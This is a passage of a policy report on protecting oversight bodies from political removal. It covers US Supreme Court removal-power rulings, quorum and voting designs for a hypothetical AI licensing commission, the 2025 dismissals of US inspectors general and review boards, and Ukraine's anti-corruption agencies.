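A democratic argument underlies the constitutional history, and it also applies to AI oversight. A commission that refused to license a leading AI model could affect the economy and national defence, and voters who thought the refusal wrong could not vote the commissioners out. If the president controls the commission, they can at least vote against the president or his party. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He took the idea from Alexander Hamilton, who warned in 1788 that an executive made up of several people tends to hide its faults.

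Roberts also denied that removal protection takes politics out of an agency. He argued that an agency free of the president comes more under the influence of Congress, which controls its budget and its laws. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who has since joined the Court and dissented in this case. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that the experts had never been as neutral as the theory supposed. Humphrey was a failed Senate candidate with close links to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, an article for a group that campaigns for limited government, Caruso (2026) complains that protected officials set policy, enforced it and judged disputes with "no meaningful check on their power".

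This argument works best for decisions that everyone can see. If a commission refuses a license at the president's request, voters can judge both the refusal and the president. They have much less information if a commissioner who fears dismissal drops an inspection before anyone asks. European judges called this behavior "prior compliance". Voters also choose a president on many issues, so even a well-known decision about AI may not change an election.

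### The objections

Sotomayor, with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the president already had plenty of influence. He usually names an independent agency's chair and can steer its policies through the budget. The FTC's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next even while its members were protected from removal, and the president could always remove a member who neglected the job. In her view, Congress had balanced presidential influence against the public's need for continuity and impartial decisions.

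Sotomayor also disputed the history. The only removal power the Constitution mentions is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Congress has protected the members of some commissions from removal since 1887, and presidents of both parties signed the laws. Congress gave these agencies their powers on the understanding that the president would not control them completely, and he now has those powers without that limit. Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

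Gorsuch joined the majority but shared part of this worry. Many agencies write rules and judge cases as well as enforce the law, and the president can now direct and coordinate all of that work. He wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, only to face a new rule from a second and a prosecution begun by a third.

A president could interfere with an AI licensing commission in the same way, either to protect a developer or to punish one. If such a commission had existed during the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, and the president could fire its members at will, the administration could have used it to put more pressure on the company. Even developers who want light regulation therefore have a reason to want the regulator to be independent.

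Neither side offers much evidence about how agencies perform with and without removal protection. Sotomayor conceded that nobody knows with certainty whether the change will make government more responsive or more oppressive, which she thought was a reason to leave the choice to Congress and the president.

### What the Court left open

The ruling covers the FTC and sets a rule for similar agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar removal protections at dozens of agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". The NRC would struggle to distinguish itself from the FTC, because it also makes binding rules and enforces them against private companies.

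The Court did not define the limits of executive power. It said that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore be able to protect the leaders of an AI testing body from removal if the body measured models and reported to Congress but could not license, make rules or bring cases. If so, Congress could protect a safety institute more easily than a licensing commission.

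The decision also leaves the protection of less senior officials uncertain. The Court did not discuss ordinary civil servants or "inferior officers", who work under an agency's leaders and are often appointed by them. Older rulings allow Congress to protect both groups. But the majority insisted that a chain of command must run from the president to the lowest officers, and Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) says the decision "opens the door" to arguments that the president can dismiss them too. According to Gorsuch, the government has already reclassified tens of thousands of posts so that their holders lose most civil service protection. The people who test AI models or inspect reactors do most of an oversight body's work, so removing their protection could matter more than removing the protection of five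 commissioners.

The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court also did not decide whether its ruling affects an agency's earlier decisions, and that companies may now challenge decisions made by agencies whose structure was unlawful. The majority noted that in similar cases, such as the 2010 ruling on the audit board, it had struck out only the removal provision. That approach leaves an agency's powers in place and gives the president control of them.

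### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day the Court reached a different result for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its board has seven governors who serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing one of them, Lisa Cook, whose term runs to 2038. He cited another federal official's allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Fifteen days later a district court ordered that she could stay in office while she fought the removal.

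*Trump v. Cook* upheld that order by five votes to four. Roberts wrote the opinion, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three who had dissented in Slaughter's case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority made several rulings:

- Courts can review whether the president had cause to remove a governor.
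- Cause must pass a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.
- The president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond, though this can take place in writing.
- A court can keep a governor in office during the case if she is otherwise entitled to such an order.
- The limit on removing governors is constitutional.

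Summaries of the case disagree about the last point. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrow ruling about Cook's chance to argue her case. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) says that the Court "has not definitively resolved the constitutional issue". But the Congressional Research Service and Paul, Weiss report that the majority upheld the protection, and the justices wrote as if it had. Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented partly because she thought the question lay outside the case and deserved more than a few paragraphs. Sotomayor, who was in the majority, called the point a holding in her dissent in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

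The Court therefore answered the constitutional question, but the answer is fragile because it rests on a single vote and the government had never contested the point. Justice Clarence Thomas raised it in his dissent, and the majority replied because silence would "leave the public in limbo". The Court did not decide whether Trump had good cause to remove Cook, and lower courts still have to establish the facts.

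The majority justified the exception on historical grounds. The first two national banks, which Congress created in the country's early decades, also influenced the currency and operated independently of the president, and the Court held that the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition. Sotomayor agreed that some government work needs distance from politics but asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. Nuclear safety and AI regulation have no comparable precedent from the founding period, so a new AI commission would probably fall under the rule for the FTC.

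It also matters who holds the office during a lawsuit. Cook stayed on the board during hers, but in cases about members of a labour board and a civil service board, the Court suspended orders that had kept them in office. It thought the government was likely to win and wanted to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements. An official who gets an early order can keep working, unlike Hungary's data protection commissioner.

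### How Congress could design an AI licensing commission

Suppose Congress created an AI licensing commission modelled on the NRC, with five members serving staggered terms and at most three from one party. Developers would need its license before releasing their most powerful models. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could dismiss any member at any time. The Congressional Research Service describes ways Congress can still limit the president's influence over such bodies, but warns that some of these could make an agency slow or unable to act.

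A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part for a body to act. Many commissions have no quorum set by statute. The effect of a quorum or a minimum-vote rule depends on how many members the president dismisses. The table assumes that the president's party holds three of the five seats and that the Senate has not confirmed any replacements.

| Rule | He dismisses the two members from outside his party | He dismisses any three members |
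|---|---|---|
| A majority of sitting members is enough | The other three can decide | The other two can decide |
| Quorum of three | The other three can decide | No decisions |
| Quorum of four | No decisions | No decisions |
| Four votes needed to act | No decisions | No decisions |

A quorum of four, unlike a quorum of three, would prevent a repeat of what Trump did at the FTC, where he dismissed only the members from the other party. The president's allies could not carry on alone, so he would have to keep at least one minority member or persuade the Senate to confirm someone else.

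But a president who wants no AI oversight would gain from the same rule, because he could prevent a quorum by dismissing two members and nominating no replacements. A higher quorum would reduce the number of people he has to dismiss. Dismissals left a federal privacy board without a quorum in 2025.

The effect of a paralyzed commission depends on what the law allows when the commission cannot act. If developers need a license to release a powerful model, a commission without a quorum blocks every new release. Developers would then press the president to fill the seats, which would give him a reason to bargain with the Senate. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects within, say, 90 days, a commission without a quorum cannot object and every release goes ahead. A strict licensing rule therefore protects better than any particular quorum, but it does not help with models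 that already have licenses, because nobody could suspend them.

Congress could reduce this last danger by letting the commission's staff continue inspections and order emergency suspensions without a quorum. But if the president chose the chair and the chair ran the staff, the president's appointee would control these powers just when the other commissioners had gone.

Congress could require four votes out of five for a decision, which would give the minority party's members a say as long as they both held their seats. The law would have to base the threshold on all five seats, including vacant ones. If it required four-fifths of the members in office, the president could dismiss two and the other three could decide unanimously.

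A uniform rule would also let two members block a suspension as easily as a license. Congress could instead require four votes to grant a license or relax a safety rule, and only three to order a test or suspend a model. The president would most likely respond by dismissing a stubborn minority member and nominating an independent who shared his views. The limit on seats held by one party would not stop him, because an independent would not count toward it.

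The Senate could refuse such a nominee, but it cannot stop the dismissal that created the vacancy, because in *Myers* the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent to removals. Congress could also require confirmation for officials below the commissioners, such as the head of testing, so that the president could not quickly install a loyal replacement. Confirmation is a check only if the Senate is willing to resist the president, and it may not be when his party controls it. Refusing nominees also would not revive a commission that the president wants to keep idle.

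Congress can tell an agency how to make decisions even though it cannot protect the people who make them from removal. It could require the AI commission to publish its test results within 60 days, explain in writing any decision to overrule its technical staff, and take public comments before changing a rule. These duties would bind the president's allies as much as anyone else. If officials ignored these duties, someone with the right to sue could go to court.

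Congress would have to write such duties as requirements, not as permissions like the one in the bill on the US AI testing center. A president could still choose commissioners who carried out the duties without much care, subject their draft rules to White House review, or propose a budget too small for the testing the law requires.

If Congress thinks a commission has become a tool of the president, it can take back the commission's powers, divide them among other agencies or abolish the commission. Gorsuch explained that this is difficult because a president who values the powers will veto the bill, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to recover what it gave away by a simple majority. The same obstacle makes it hard to repair the NRC or the FTC by legislation.

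A new AI commission has an advantage here, because Congress could limit its powers before granting them. Congress could give testing to a separate body that reports to it and leave the commission with licensing alone. It could also make the licensing power expire after a few years, so that the president would need Congress to renew it. But a Congress that opposed oversight, or was merely divided, could then end licensing by not renewing the power.

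Even with all five measures, the president could leave seats empty, dismiss members and request less funding. The measures would do more to stop him from using the commission for his own ends than to make it act when he wants it idle. Of the five, the ban on releasing powerful models without a license would do the most to counter inaction, because delays would hurt developers too.

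## US inspectors general and review boards removed in 2025

In President Donald Trump's first week back in office, his administration moved to remove 17 inspectors general, three members of a privacy board and every member of a board that investigated cyberattacks. A statute required a month's notice to Congress before an inspector general could be removed. The privacy board's statute did not expressly limit removal, and the cyber board was established only by executive order. All of these officials lost their posts within days, and only two, both members of the privacy board, won a court order to return.

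### Inspectors general and the 2022 notice rule

An inspector general looks for waste, fraud and misconduct inside a government department. The role dates from the Watergate scandal, when Congress wanted independent auditors inside the departments, according to The Washington Times (2025). The president can dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason. In 2020 Trump dismissed two because he had lost confidence in them, and refused to give members of Congress the fuller explanation they wanted.

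Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the president to notify it 30 days before an inspector general's removal takes effect and to give "detailed and case-specific reasons", Law & Crime reports. The inspector general stays in office during that month, and legislators have time to object or to ask what the inspector general was investigating. The rule does not limit what the president's reasons can be, and he can still go ahead if legislators object.

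On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress first. They included all but two of those at cabinet agencies, and each received the same two-sentence email giving "changing priorities" as the reason, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. The agencies then cut off the dismissed officials' access to devices, networks and buildings. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" in a statement quoted by Government Executive (2025).

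The offices kept their staff and legal duties, so they did not strictly lose their function, but Trump could now choose who led them. Between March and May he nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies whose former inspectors general had sued him, and two of those nominations moved forward in June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The Senate could have given the notice rule some force without a lawsuit by refusing to consider any replacement until Trump sent the missing notice.

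### Why the judge did not reinstate them

Eight dismissed inspectors general sued on 12 February 2025. On 24 September, eight months after the dismissals, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had violated the law. She called the violation "obvious" but refused to reinstate the plaintiffs.

To get such an order, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or another later remedy could not put right. Reyes reasoned that the law had guaranteed them only 30 more days in the job. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her conclusion that losing those days "is not irreparable harm". If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress the notice and lawfully dismissed them a month later.

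Because the law only delays a dismissal, the most a court could restore was that delay. Congress also lost its month of warning, but it was not a party to the case. A group of senators did file a brief supporting the plaintiffs.

The government had argued that restrictions on removing these officials violated the president's constitutional powers. Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that ruling, she told both sides to prepare for motions that could decide the case without a trial. The plaintiffs could still win a declaration that Trump broke the law, or back pay. As of July 2026 Trump had faced no consequences, although Reyes had said at a March 2025 hearing that she was uncomfortable with letting him break the law without any.

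### The council that inspectors general share

The 72 federal inspectors general share a support body, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. It trains investigators and auditors, coordinates the offices' reviews of one another's work, and handles complaints against inspectors general. According to Defense One (2025), it also runs Oversight.gov, an archive of more than 34,000 reports, and hosts 28 inspectors general's websites, where whistleblowers can learn how to report wrongdoing.

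A shared council helps inspectors general, particularly those with small offices that would struggle to run their own training program or secure website. It also lets the public search most inspectors general's reports in one place. But a single decision about the council's funding can cut off these services to every office that depends on them.

The council lost its funding on 1 October 2025. Congress had already appropriated the money for the new financial year, but an agency normally cannot spend an appropriation until the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases it, a step known as apportionment. OMB refused to release the money and had told the council so about a week earlier, according to Reason's *The White House Just Defunded a Federal Watchdog* (2025). Funding ended at midnight, and most of the websites the council hosted were offline by the start of the working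 day, according to POGO's *The Administration's Latest Attack on Oversight*. A government shutdown began the same day, but it did not cause the loss of funding, since the council already had an appropriation.

The outage took down the websites of inspectors general at agencies as varied as the Agriculture, Education and Justice departments, AmeriCorps and the Export-Import Bank, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*. The tax administration's watchdog also lost its site, along with the data and reports on it. *Watchdog websites go dark as White House cuts funds* (Bogardus, 2025) reported that the public could no longer file whistleblower complaints online at many agencies. Even the inspector general for the Architect of the Capitol, whose office serves Congress, had to put up a temporary page with only hotline details. The president has no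 authority over that office, but his budget staff controlled the funding for its website's host.

OMB said that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan and that some had lied to the public. The council examines complaints against inspectors general, so it could have helped address any such misconduct. Defunding it made inspectors general less accountable as well as less visible. Representative Walkinshaw asked OMB how federal employees would submit these complaints once the council lost its funding.

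Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds* reports that the council's money sat in an account it could draw on in any year. This protected the council from delays in Congress's budget process, but not from OMB. The American audit board's fee income has the same weakness.

Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley, protested in a letter that any harm would be "solely due to OMB's decision". Congressional pressure may have had some effect, because the Democratic senator Cantwell noted that OMB had since released money it had withheld from another oversight committee, probably the one that monitors pandemic spending, which Collins and Grassley had also defended in their letter. But the Committee on House Administration Democrats (2025) were still protesting about the council's missing funds on 16 October.

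The council hosted websites for 28 of the 72 inspectors general. The others could keep their sites online, which limited the damage, although the public lost access to their reports on Oversight.gov. The Brookings Institution, a research organization, had also saved a copy of the tax watchdog's website, as it explains in *As oversight weakens, protecting IRS data is essential* (2025). A copy keeps old reports available, but people cannot use it to file new complaints. A central clearinghouse for AI audits would likewise need to store its results in several places, so that they remain available if one goes offline.

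### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether the government respects privacy and civil liberties when it fights terrorism. Congress created it on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. On 21 January 2025 a White House official asked Democratic members by email to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). When they refused, the White House dismissed them.

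Travis LeBlanc, Edward Felten and Sharon Bradford Franklin lost their seats on the privacy oversight board. Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* reports that this left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, too few for a quorum. LeBlanc and Felten, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, sued, alleging that the sole purpose of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy.

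The central question in the case was whether the president needs a reason to dismiss a board member, since the statute does not explicitly require one. Judge Reggie Walton found that the board's design as an independent body implied such a requirement, and on 21 May 2025 he ordered the government to treat both men as members. Bloomberg Government's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned* reports that he also counted the lost quorum in their favour, because Congress would need independent advice when it debated renewing surveillance powers.

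The appeals court suspended his order on 1 July, after 41 days, reasoning that the president can remove senior officers at will unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* reports that the court also thought making the president work with officers he had removed would irreparably harm him. Reyes later held that the inspectors general suffered no irreparable harm from losing their posts. Courts that weigh the two sides' interests this way will seldom keep a dismissed official in office while a case continues.

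Both sides cite Congress's 2007 rewrite of the statute. The Justice Department says it is implausible that Congress created a removal restriction in such a thorough revision without writing it down, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). The members' lawyer replies that Congress showed it wanted the board to be independent by taking it out of the president's executive office and deleting a crucial clause, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 17 November in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*. One explicit sentence in the statute would have settled most of this argument, which is a practical warning to anyone drafting an AI oversight law.

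The appeals judges were still considering the case that day, almost 22 months after the emails. The delay has reduced what a victory could achieve, because Walton's order allowed Felten to serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but his return alone would not restore the quorum, since he and Williams would be the only two members.

The staff kept working, and in April 2026 they published a report on Section 702, the law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. Congress had to renew the law that month or let it lapse. According to the report, the FBI's searches about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and compliance with the latest search rules was 98.5%. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) said the report made a strong case for renewal.

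These figures may well be right, and the staff did raise some concerns, including that the stricter rules might make agents reluctant to run proper searches. But a staff report is not backed by a vote of members from both parties, so legislators could not tell whether the Democrats would have accepted its conclusions or published a dissent. The board therefore lost some of its legitimacy, though it kept much of its capacity to investigate.

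### Whether European reliance protected the board

The European Union limits when personal data can be sent to countries that do not protect it adequately. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that companies could send data to American firms that joined a new privacy framework. That decision relied on the privacy board in two ways.

The privacy board's main role concerned the Data Protection Review Court, an American body that reviews Europeans' complaints about US surveillance. The Attorney General consults the board before appointing the court's judges, according to eucrim. *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, also from eucrim, lists the board as one of four layers of oversight over the intelligence agencies, along with inspectors general, the Intelligence Oversight Board and committees of Congress. Within one week, Trump had dismissed most of the privacy board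 and 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. A president can remove the people in three of the four layers, so the layers offer less redundancy than they seem to.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, arguing that the review court was not independent of the American government. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found enough safeguards in the appointment process and in a rule that only the Attorney General could dismiss the judges, and only for cause, according to PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US Data Privacy Framework in Latombe case*.

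The privacy board's empty seats did not change the result, because the General Court judged the decision on the facts of July 2023. EU Law Analysis (2025) objects that the Court of Justice, the higher court, had previously considered the situation at the time of the appeal. The General Court's approach spares companies from a sudden ruling after every change in Washington. But it leaves any later weakening of American oversight to the Commission, which negotiated the framework and has an interest in keeping it.

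Max Schrems, a campaigner whose earlier lawsuit brought down the previous transfer agreement, thinks the General Court misjudged American law. His organization, noyb, argues in *EU-US Data Transfers* that the review court's independence rests on an executive order, which a president can withdraw. He called Latombe's challenge narrow and was considering a broader one. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, and the official notice (EUR-Lex, 2025) lists the United States among the other parties. If the higher court considers events since 2023, the state of the privacy board could matter much more.

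European reliance on the board did not deter the White House. The Commission could have threatened to suspend the decision, but suspension would also have hurt European companies that send data to the United States, so the threat would not have been very credible. Europe also had little reason to expect an independent board, since it does not require foreign watchdogs to have the "complete independence" it demands of its own data protection authorities.

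So far, this reliance has mainly spread the damage. Europeans have lost some of the oversight that the Commission counted on when it allowed the transfers, and companies face a greater risk that a court will stop those transfers. The damage is still limited because the Commission's decision survived its first challenge. Foreign regulators also relied on the American audit board, but that did not protect its leaders either.

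### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Joe Biden established the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate major cyberattacks and recommend improvements. Its members came from government and the private sector. According to Gizmodo's *Trump’s DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*, the board's earlier subjects included the hacking group Lapsus$ and a 2023 breach of Microsoft email accounts. In late 2024 it began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a group linked to China that had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies.

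On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) quotes his memo, which called for "eliminating the misuse of resources" and invited outgoing members to reapply. The memo did not name the cyber review board, so the board may not have been a specific target, but the dismissals left it with no members to finish the Salt Typhoon investigation.

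The dismissed Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) members had few grounds to sue, because no statute gave them fixed terms or limited their removal. They were also mostly silent in public, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. The US government's AI testing center also lacks a statutory basis, but it was still testing models almost 22 months into the same administration. A weak legal basis makes a body easy to disable, but it doesn't determine whether or when a government will do so.

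### What legal protection changed

| Body | Legal basis | Time to loss of function | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Statute with 30 days' notice | Leaders lost their posts in a day; offices continued | A finding that Trump broke the law, but no reinstatement |
| Their shared council | Statute and appropriated money | About a week after OMB's warning | None by mid-October 2025 |
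| Privacy board | Statute with no express limit on removal | A few days, though staff kept working | Reinstatement order, suspended after 41 days |
| Cyber board | Executive order | One day | None |

Legal protection did little to slow the removals. It mattered more afterwards, because officials protected by statute had grounds to sue and the president could not abolish their offices by memo. A future president could restore the privacy board by nominating members whom the Senate would confirm. A willing secretary could restore the cyber board even faster by appointing new members, but it could be disbanded again just as quickly.

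The dismissals came within five days of one another under one administration, as would be expected if oversight bodies tend to be weakened together. This is weak evidence, since these bodies are known for the dismissals and many others kept their leaders that week. The timing does suggest that oversight bodies are especially vulnerable in a new president's first days. Officials can prepare emails and memos before the inauguration, while legislators and courts can respond only after the dismissals have taken effect.

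Only the inspectors general had an explicit rule about removal, yet the privacy board's members briefly won reinstatement and the inspectors general did not. The outcomes differed because the board members claimed a larger loss. If the president needed good cause to dismiss LeBlanc, LeBlanc was entitled to the rest of his term, whereas an inspector general who should have received notice was entitled to only 30 more days.

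Congress could make a notice rule harder to ignore by barring any successor from taking office until 30 days after the president gave notice. A president who wanted no oversight might still skip the notice and leave the post empty, so the rule would work only if a career deputy could run the office with full powers in the meantime. Courts might also reject such a limit on the president.

*Trump v. Slaughter* has made good-cause protection doubtful for agencies that regulate private companies. The privacy board investigates, advises and reports, much as an AI testing body would, but does not regulate anyone. The appeals court's ruling in the board's case could therefore indicate whether Congress may still protect the leaders of such a body from dismissal. But the judges will reach that question only if they first agree with Walton that the statute protects the board's members.

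## Anti-corruption agencies in Ukraine, South Africa and Guatemala

Anti-corruption agencies investigate ministers, legislators and presidents, many of whom have the power to weaken or abolish them. Governments therefore try to weaken these agencies more often than they try to weaken bodies that inspect companies, and they have a stronger personal motive to do so. In Ukraine, South Africa and Guatemala, politicians moved against agencies that had investigated people in or close to power. Ukraine's agencies regained their independence nine days after losing it, but the South African and Guatemalan agencies closed permanently.

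### Ukraine's investigator, prosecutor and court

Ukraine built its anti-corruption system after the 2014 revolution that removed President Viktor Yanukovych. According to *Launching an effective anti-corruption court*, a guide from the anti-corruption resource centre U4, the country set up two bodies in 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates high-level cases, and the Specialized Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) takes them to court.

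At first most of these cases went to ordinary district courts. NABU had investigated 745 cases by June 2019, and prosecutors had sent 176 to court by the end of 2018, but they had won convictions in only 28, mostly through plea agreements. District judges had too many other cases and no training in complex corruption. Many had lower pay and weaker security guarantees than the prosecutors, and some seemed to delay cases on purpose. This supports the capacity claim about oversight bodies, because the investigators and prosecutors could achieve little without a third institution, the courts, to try their cases effectively.

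The High Anti-Corruption Court opened in September 2019 to fill the gap. Six foreign experts helped a 16-member Ukrainian commission choose its judges. If at least three experts objected to a candidate, the two groups voted together, and the candidate needed the votes of at least three experts and nine commission members. Any four experts could therefore block an appointment. Foreigners had also played a large role in choosing NABU's head.

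Foreign experts are useful on such panels because they do not depend on the president for their next job. But the panels only control who gets the posts, so a government that cannot install a loyal judge or investigator can still change what the office is allowed to do.

Conditions on foreign money had helped to create the court. President Petro Poroshenko resisted it, saying that "all courts should be anti-corruption courts". The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made future support depend on the court, and the European Union tied one aid payment to the court's budget and the start of judicial selection, and another to the judges' appointment. U4 concludes that these conditions appear to have been necessary, although Ukrainian campaigners had demanded the court before the IMF and the EU did. So by 2025 Ukraine's leaders had good reason to expect lenders to care what happened to these agencies.

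### The law of July 2025

RBC-Ukraine reported that NABU had opened cases against several people close to President Volodymyr Zelensky, including Oleksii Chernyshov, who was deputy prime minister until mid-July 2025. That month the security service (SBU), the prosecutor general's office and another investigative agency carried out at least 70 searches at NABU. Two NABU detectives were under arrest on treason charges until December, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How a corruption scandal and loyalty to Zelensky brought down Ukraine’s prosecutor*. The SBU said the operation was meant to counter Russian influence in the bureau. Critics called it revenge for NABU's investigation of Zelensky's allies.

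On 22 July parliament passed a law that put both agencies under the prosecutor general, whom the president appoints with parliament's consent. The law made the prosecutor general the de facto head of SAPO and let him close cases on his own, according to *Protests Erupt As Ukraine Tightens Control Over Anti-Corruption Agencies, Raising International Alarm*. Volodymyr Yavorsky, a human rights lawyer, told Human Rights Watch (2025) that investigators would need the prosecutor general's written permission to pursue any high-ranking official.

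The law changed the agencies' mandate so that they could do their main task only with the consent of a presidential appointee. It did not abolish either agency, dismiss its leaders or cut its budget. Zelensky signed it the same evening, and it came into force the next day.

### Which pressure worked

The protests that followed were the largest since Russia's 2022 invasion, with tens of thousands of people in several cities (Lindstrom, 2025). European officials also criticized the law, and lenders threatened to withhold money. The order of events gives some idea of how much each kind of pressure mattered. Most of the dates for the Ukrainian decisions come from Censor.NET's *NABU and the SAPO on anniversary of "cardboard protests"* (2026).

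| Date in July 2025 | Ukrainian authorities | Public and foreign reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Parliament passes the law with 263 votes; Zelensky signs it | Protests begin; the EU's enlargement commissioner objects |
| 23 | The law takes effect; Zelensky meets the agencies' heads | Protests continue; EU officials ask Kyiv for an explanation |
| 24 | Zelensky submits a bill to restore the agencies' independence | The EU privately warns the government about its funding |
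| 25 | | The European Commission announces a smaller aid payment |
| 31 | Parliament passes the new law; Zelensky signs it | |

At first Zelensky promised only a joint plan with the agencies within two weeks, according to GMF's *Europe Must Stand Firm and Support the Will of the Ukrainian People*. By 24 July he had submitted a full bill.

The explicit threat to EU funding came too late to explain Zelensky's first retreat. Just after the vote, the Commission said that suspending funds was "not currently being discussed", according to EMPR's *$60 Billion at Stake*. The private warning is dated 24 July, the day Zelensky submitted his bill. By then he had already faced two days of protests and public criticism from Brussels. He may still have been thinking about the money, since his government depended on it and could guess what the EU might do.

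The warning probably mattered more in the following week, when lawmakers could still reject or weaken the bill. European Pravda's *EU warns Kyiv it will halt funding* (2025) reports that European officials were preparing for both possibilities. One official said that without full restoration, the EU would stop paying out loans financed by frozen Russian assets, and two European development banks would also suspend their funding. Another newspaper's sources said the EU had already paused all aid, but the official's account does not support this.

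Ukraine was expecting about €17.2 billion from the EU through the frozen-asset loans in 2025, according to Dengi.ua's *Ukraine may lose $60 billion in external financing*. The IMF warned that it could withhold another $4.8 billion, according to OSW, a Polish research institute. The $60 billion in some headlines overstates what the EU official had threatened, because European Pravda's sources expected the EU's main reform-linked program, the Ukraine Facility, to continue.

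On 25 July, the EU announced a payment to Ukraine that was about €1.5 billion less than the €4.5 billion available. Ukraine had requested a partial payment on 6 June because it had finished only 13 of 16 promised reforms, according to European Pravda's *EU reduces a fourth tranche of funding to Ukraine over unfinished reforms* (2025). One of the unfinished reforms concerned the selection of judges for the anti-corruption court. The smaller payment was not a punishment for the law, but many Ukrainians believed it was, so the announcement could still have added to the pressure on lawmakers.

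Analysts differ on which pressure mattered most. OSW (2025) attributes the quick reversal to the government's fear of a public backlash and its failure to foresee how strongly the West would respond. A commentary from the European University Viadrina gives more weight to the EU and its member states. The protests and the foreign criticism began within hours of each other, so the dates don't show which mattered more. They do suggest that the protests and political criticism started the retreat and that the threat to funding helped complete it.

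Legal safeguards had little to do with the outcome. No court struck down the first law, and lawmakers repealed it. On 31 July, 331 of the 340 members present voted for the new law, and the other nine did not vote. Given the totals in the two votes and parliament's 450 seats, at least 144 members must have voted first to end the agencies' independence and then to restore it.

The new law repealed or softened most of the changes. The prosecutor general can now move a case to another agency only in circumstances that OSW considers highly unlikely. NABU and SAPO staff helped draft the law, which made it harder for the government to restore the agencies' independence only partly.

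### Ukraine since the reversal

The agencies used their restored powers against some of the country's most powerful people. Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, resigned in November 2025 after NABU searched his premises. The next month NABU charged five lawmakers from the president's party with taking cash for votes.

In September 2026 NABU searched the offices of the prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, while investigating whether his staff had protected fraudulent call centres. He denied wrongdoing but resigned on 7 September. A week later he claimed to have signed a notice of suspicion against NABU's director, Semen Kryvonos. His own office denied that Kryvonos had been formally notified, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Former Prosecutor General Kravchenko resigns from prosecution service*. Zelensky suspended Kravchenko that day, and parliament approved his dismissal the next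 day by 317 votes to none. If the law of July 2025 had stayed in force, Kravchenko could have closed the case against his staff.

NABU and SAPO still need the prosecutor general's consent to investigate members of parliament, and SAPO's head said in August 2026 that the requirement was constraining their work. According to TVN24's *Komisja Europejska stawia warunki Ukrainie*, the European Commission wants Ukraine to abolish it. Lawmakers have a reason to keep it. A member of Zelensky's party told the Kyiv Independent that colleagues had seen Kravchenko as "a last line of defense" against charges.

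The EU has been much better at stopping Ukraine from weakening its anti-corruption safeguards than at getting it to add new ones. In November 2026 the Commission credited Ukraine's progress against corruption mainly to NABU, SAPO and the court, which had kept doing their jobs. European Pravda's *ЕС повысил оценку прогресса Украины в антикоррупции* (2026) concludes that this progress came in spite of the authorities. The Kyiv Independent's *EU says Ukraine must speed up rule of law reforms* (2026) reports that the Commission also found Ukraine had passed no law that significantly advanced the anti-corruption framework and had not completed most of a ten-point reform plan from December 2025. Demanding the repeal of one law by a set date is easier than supervising ten reforms that a government can delay separately.

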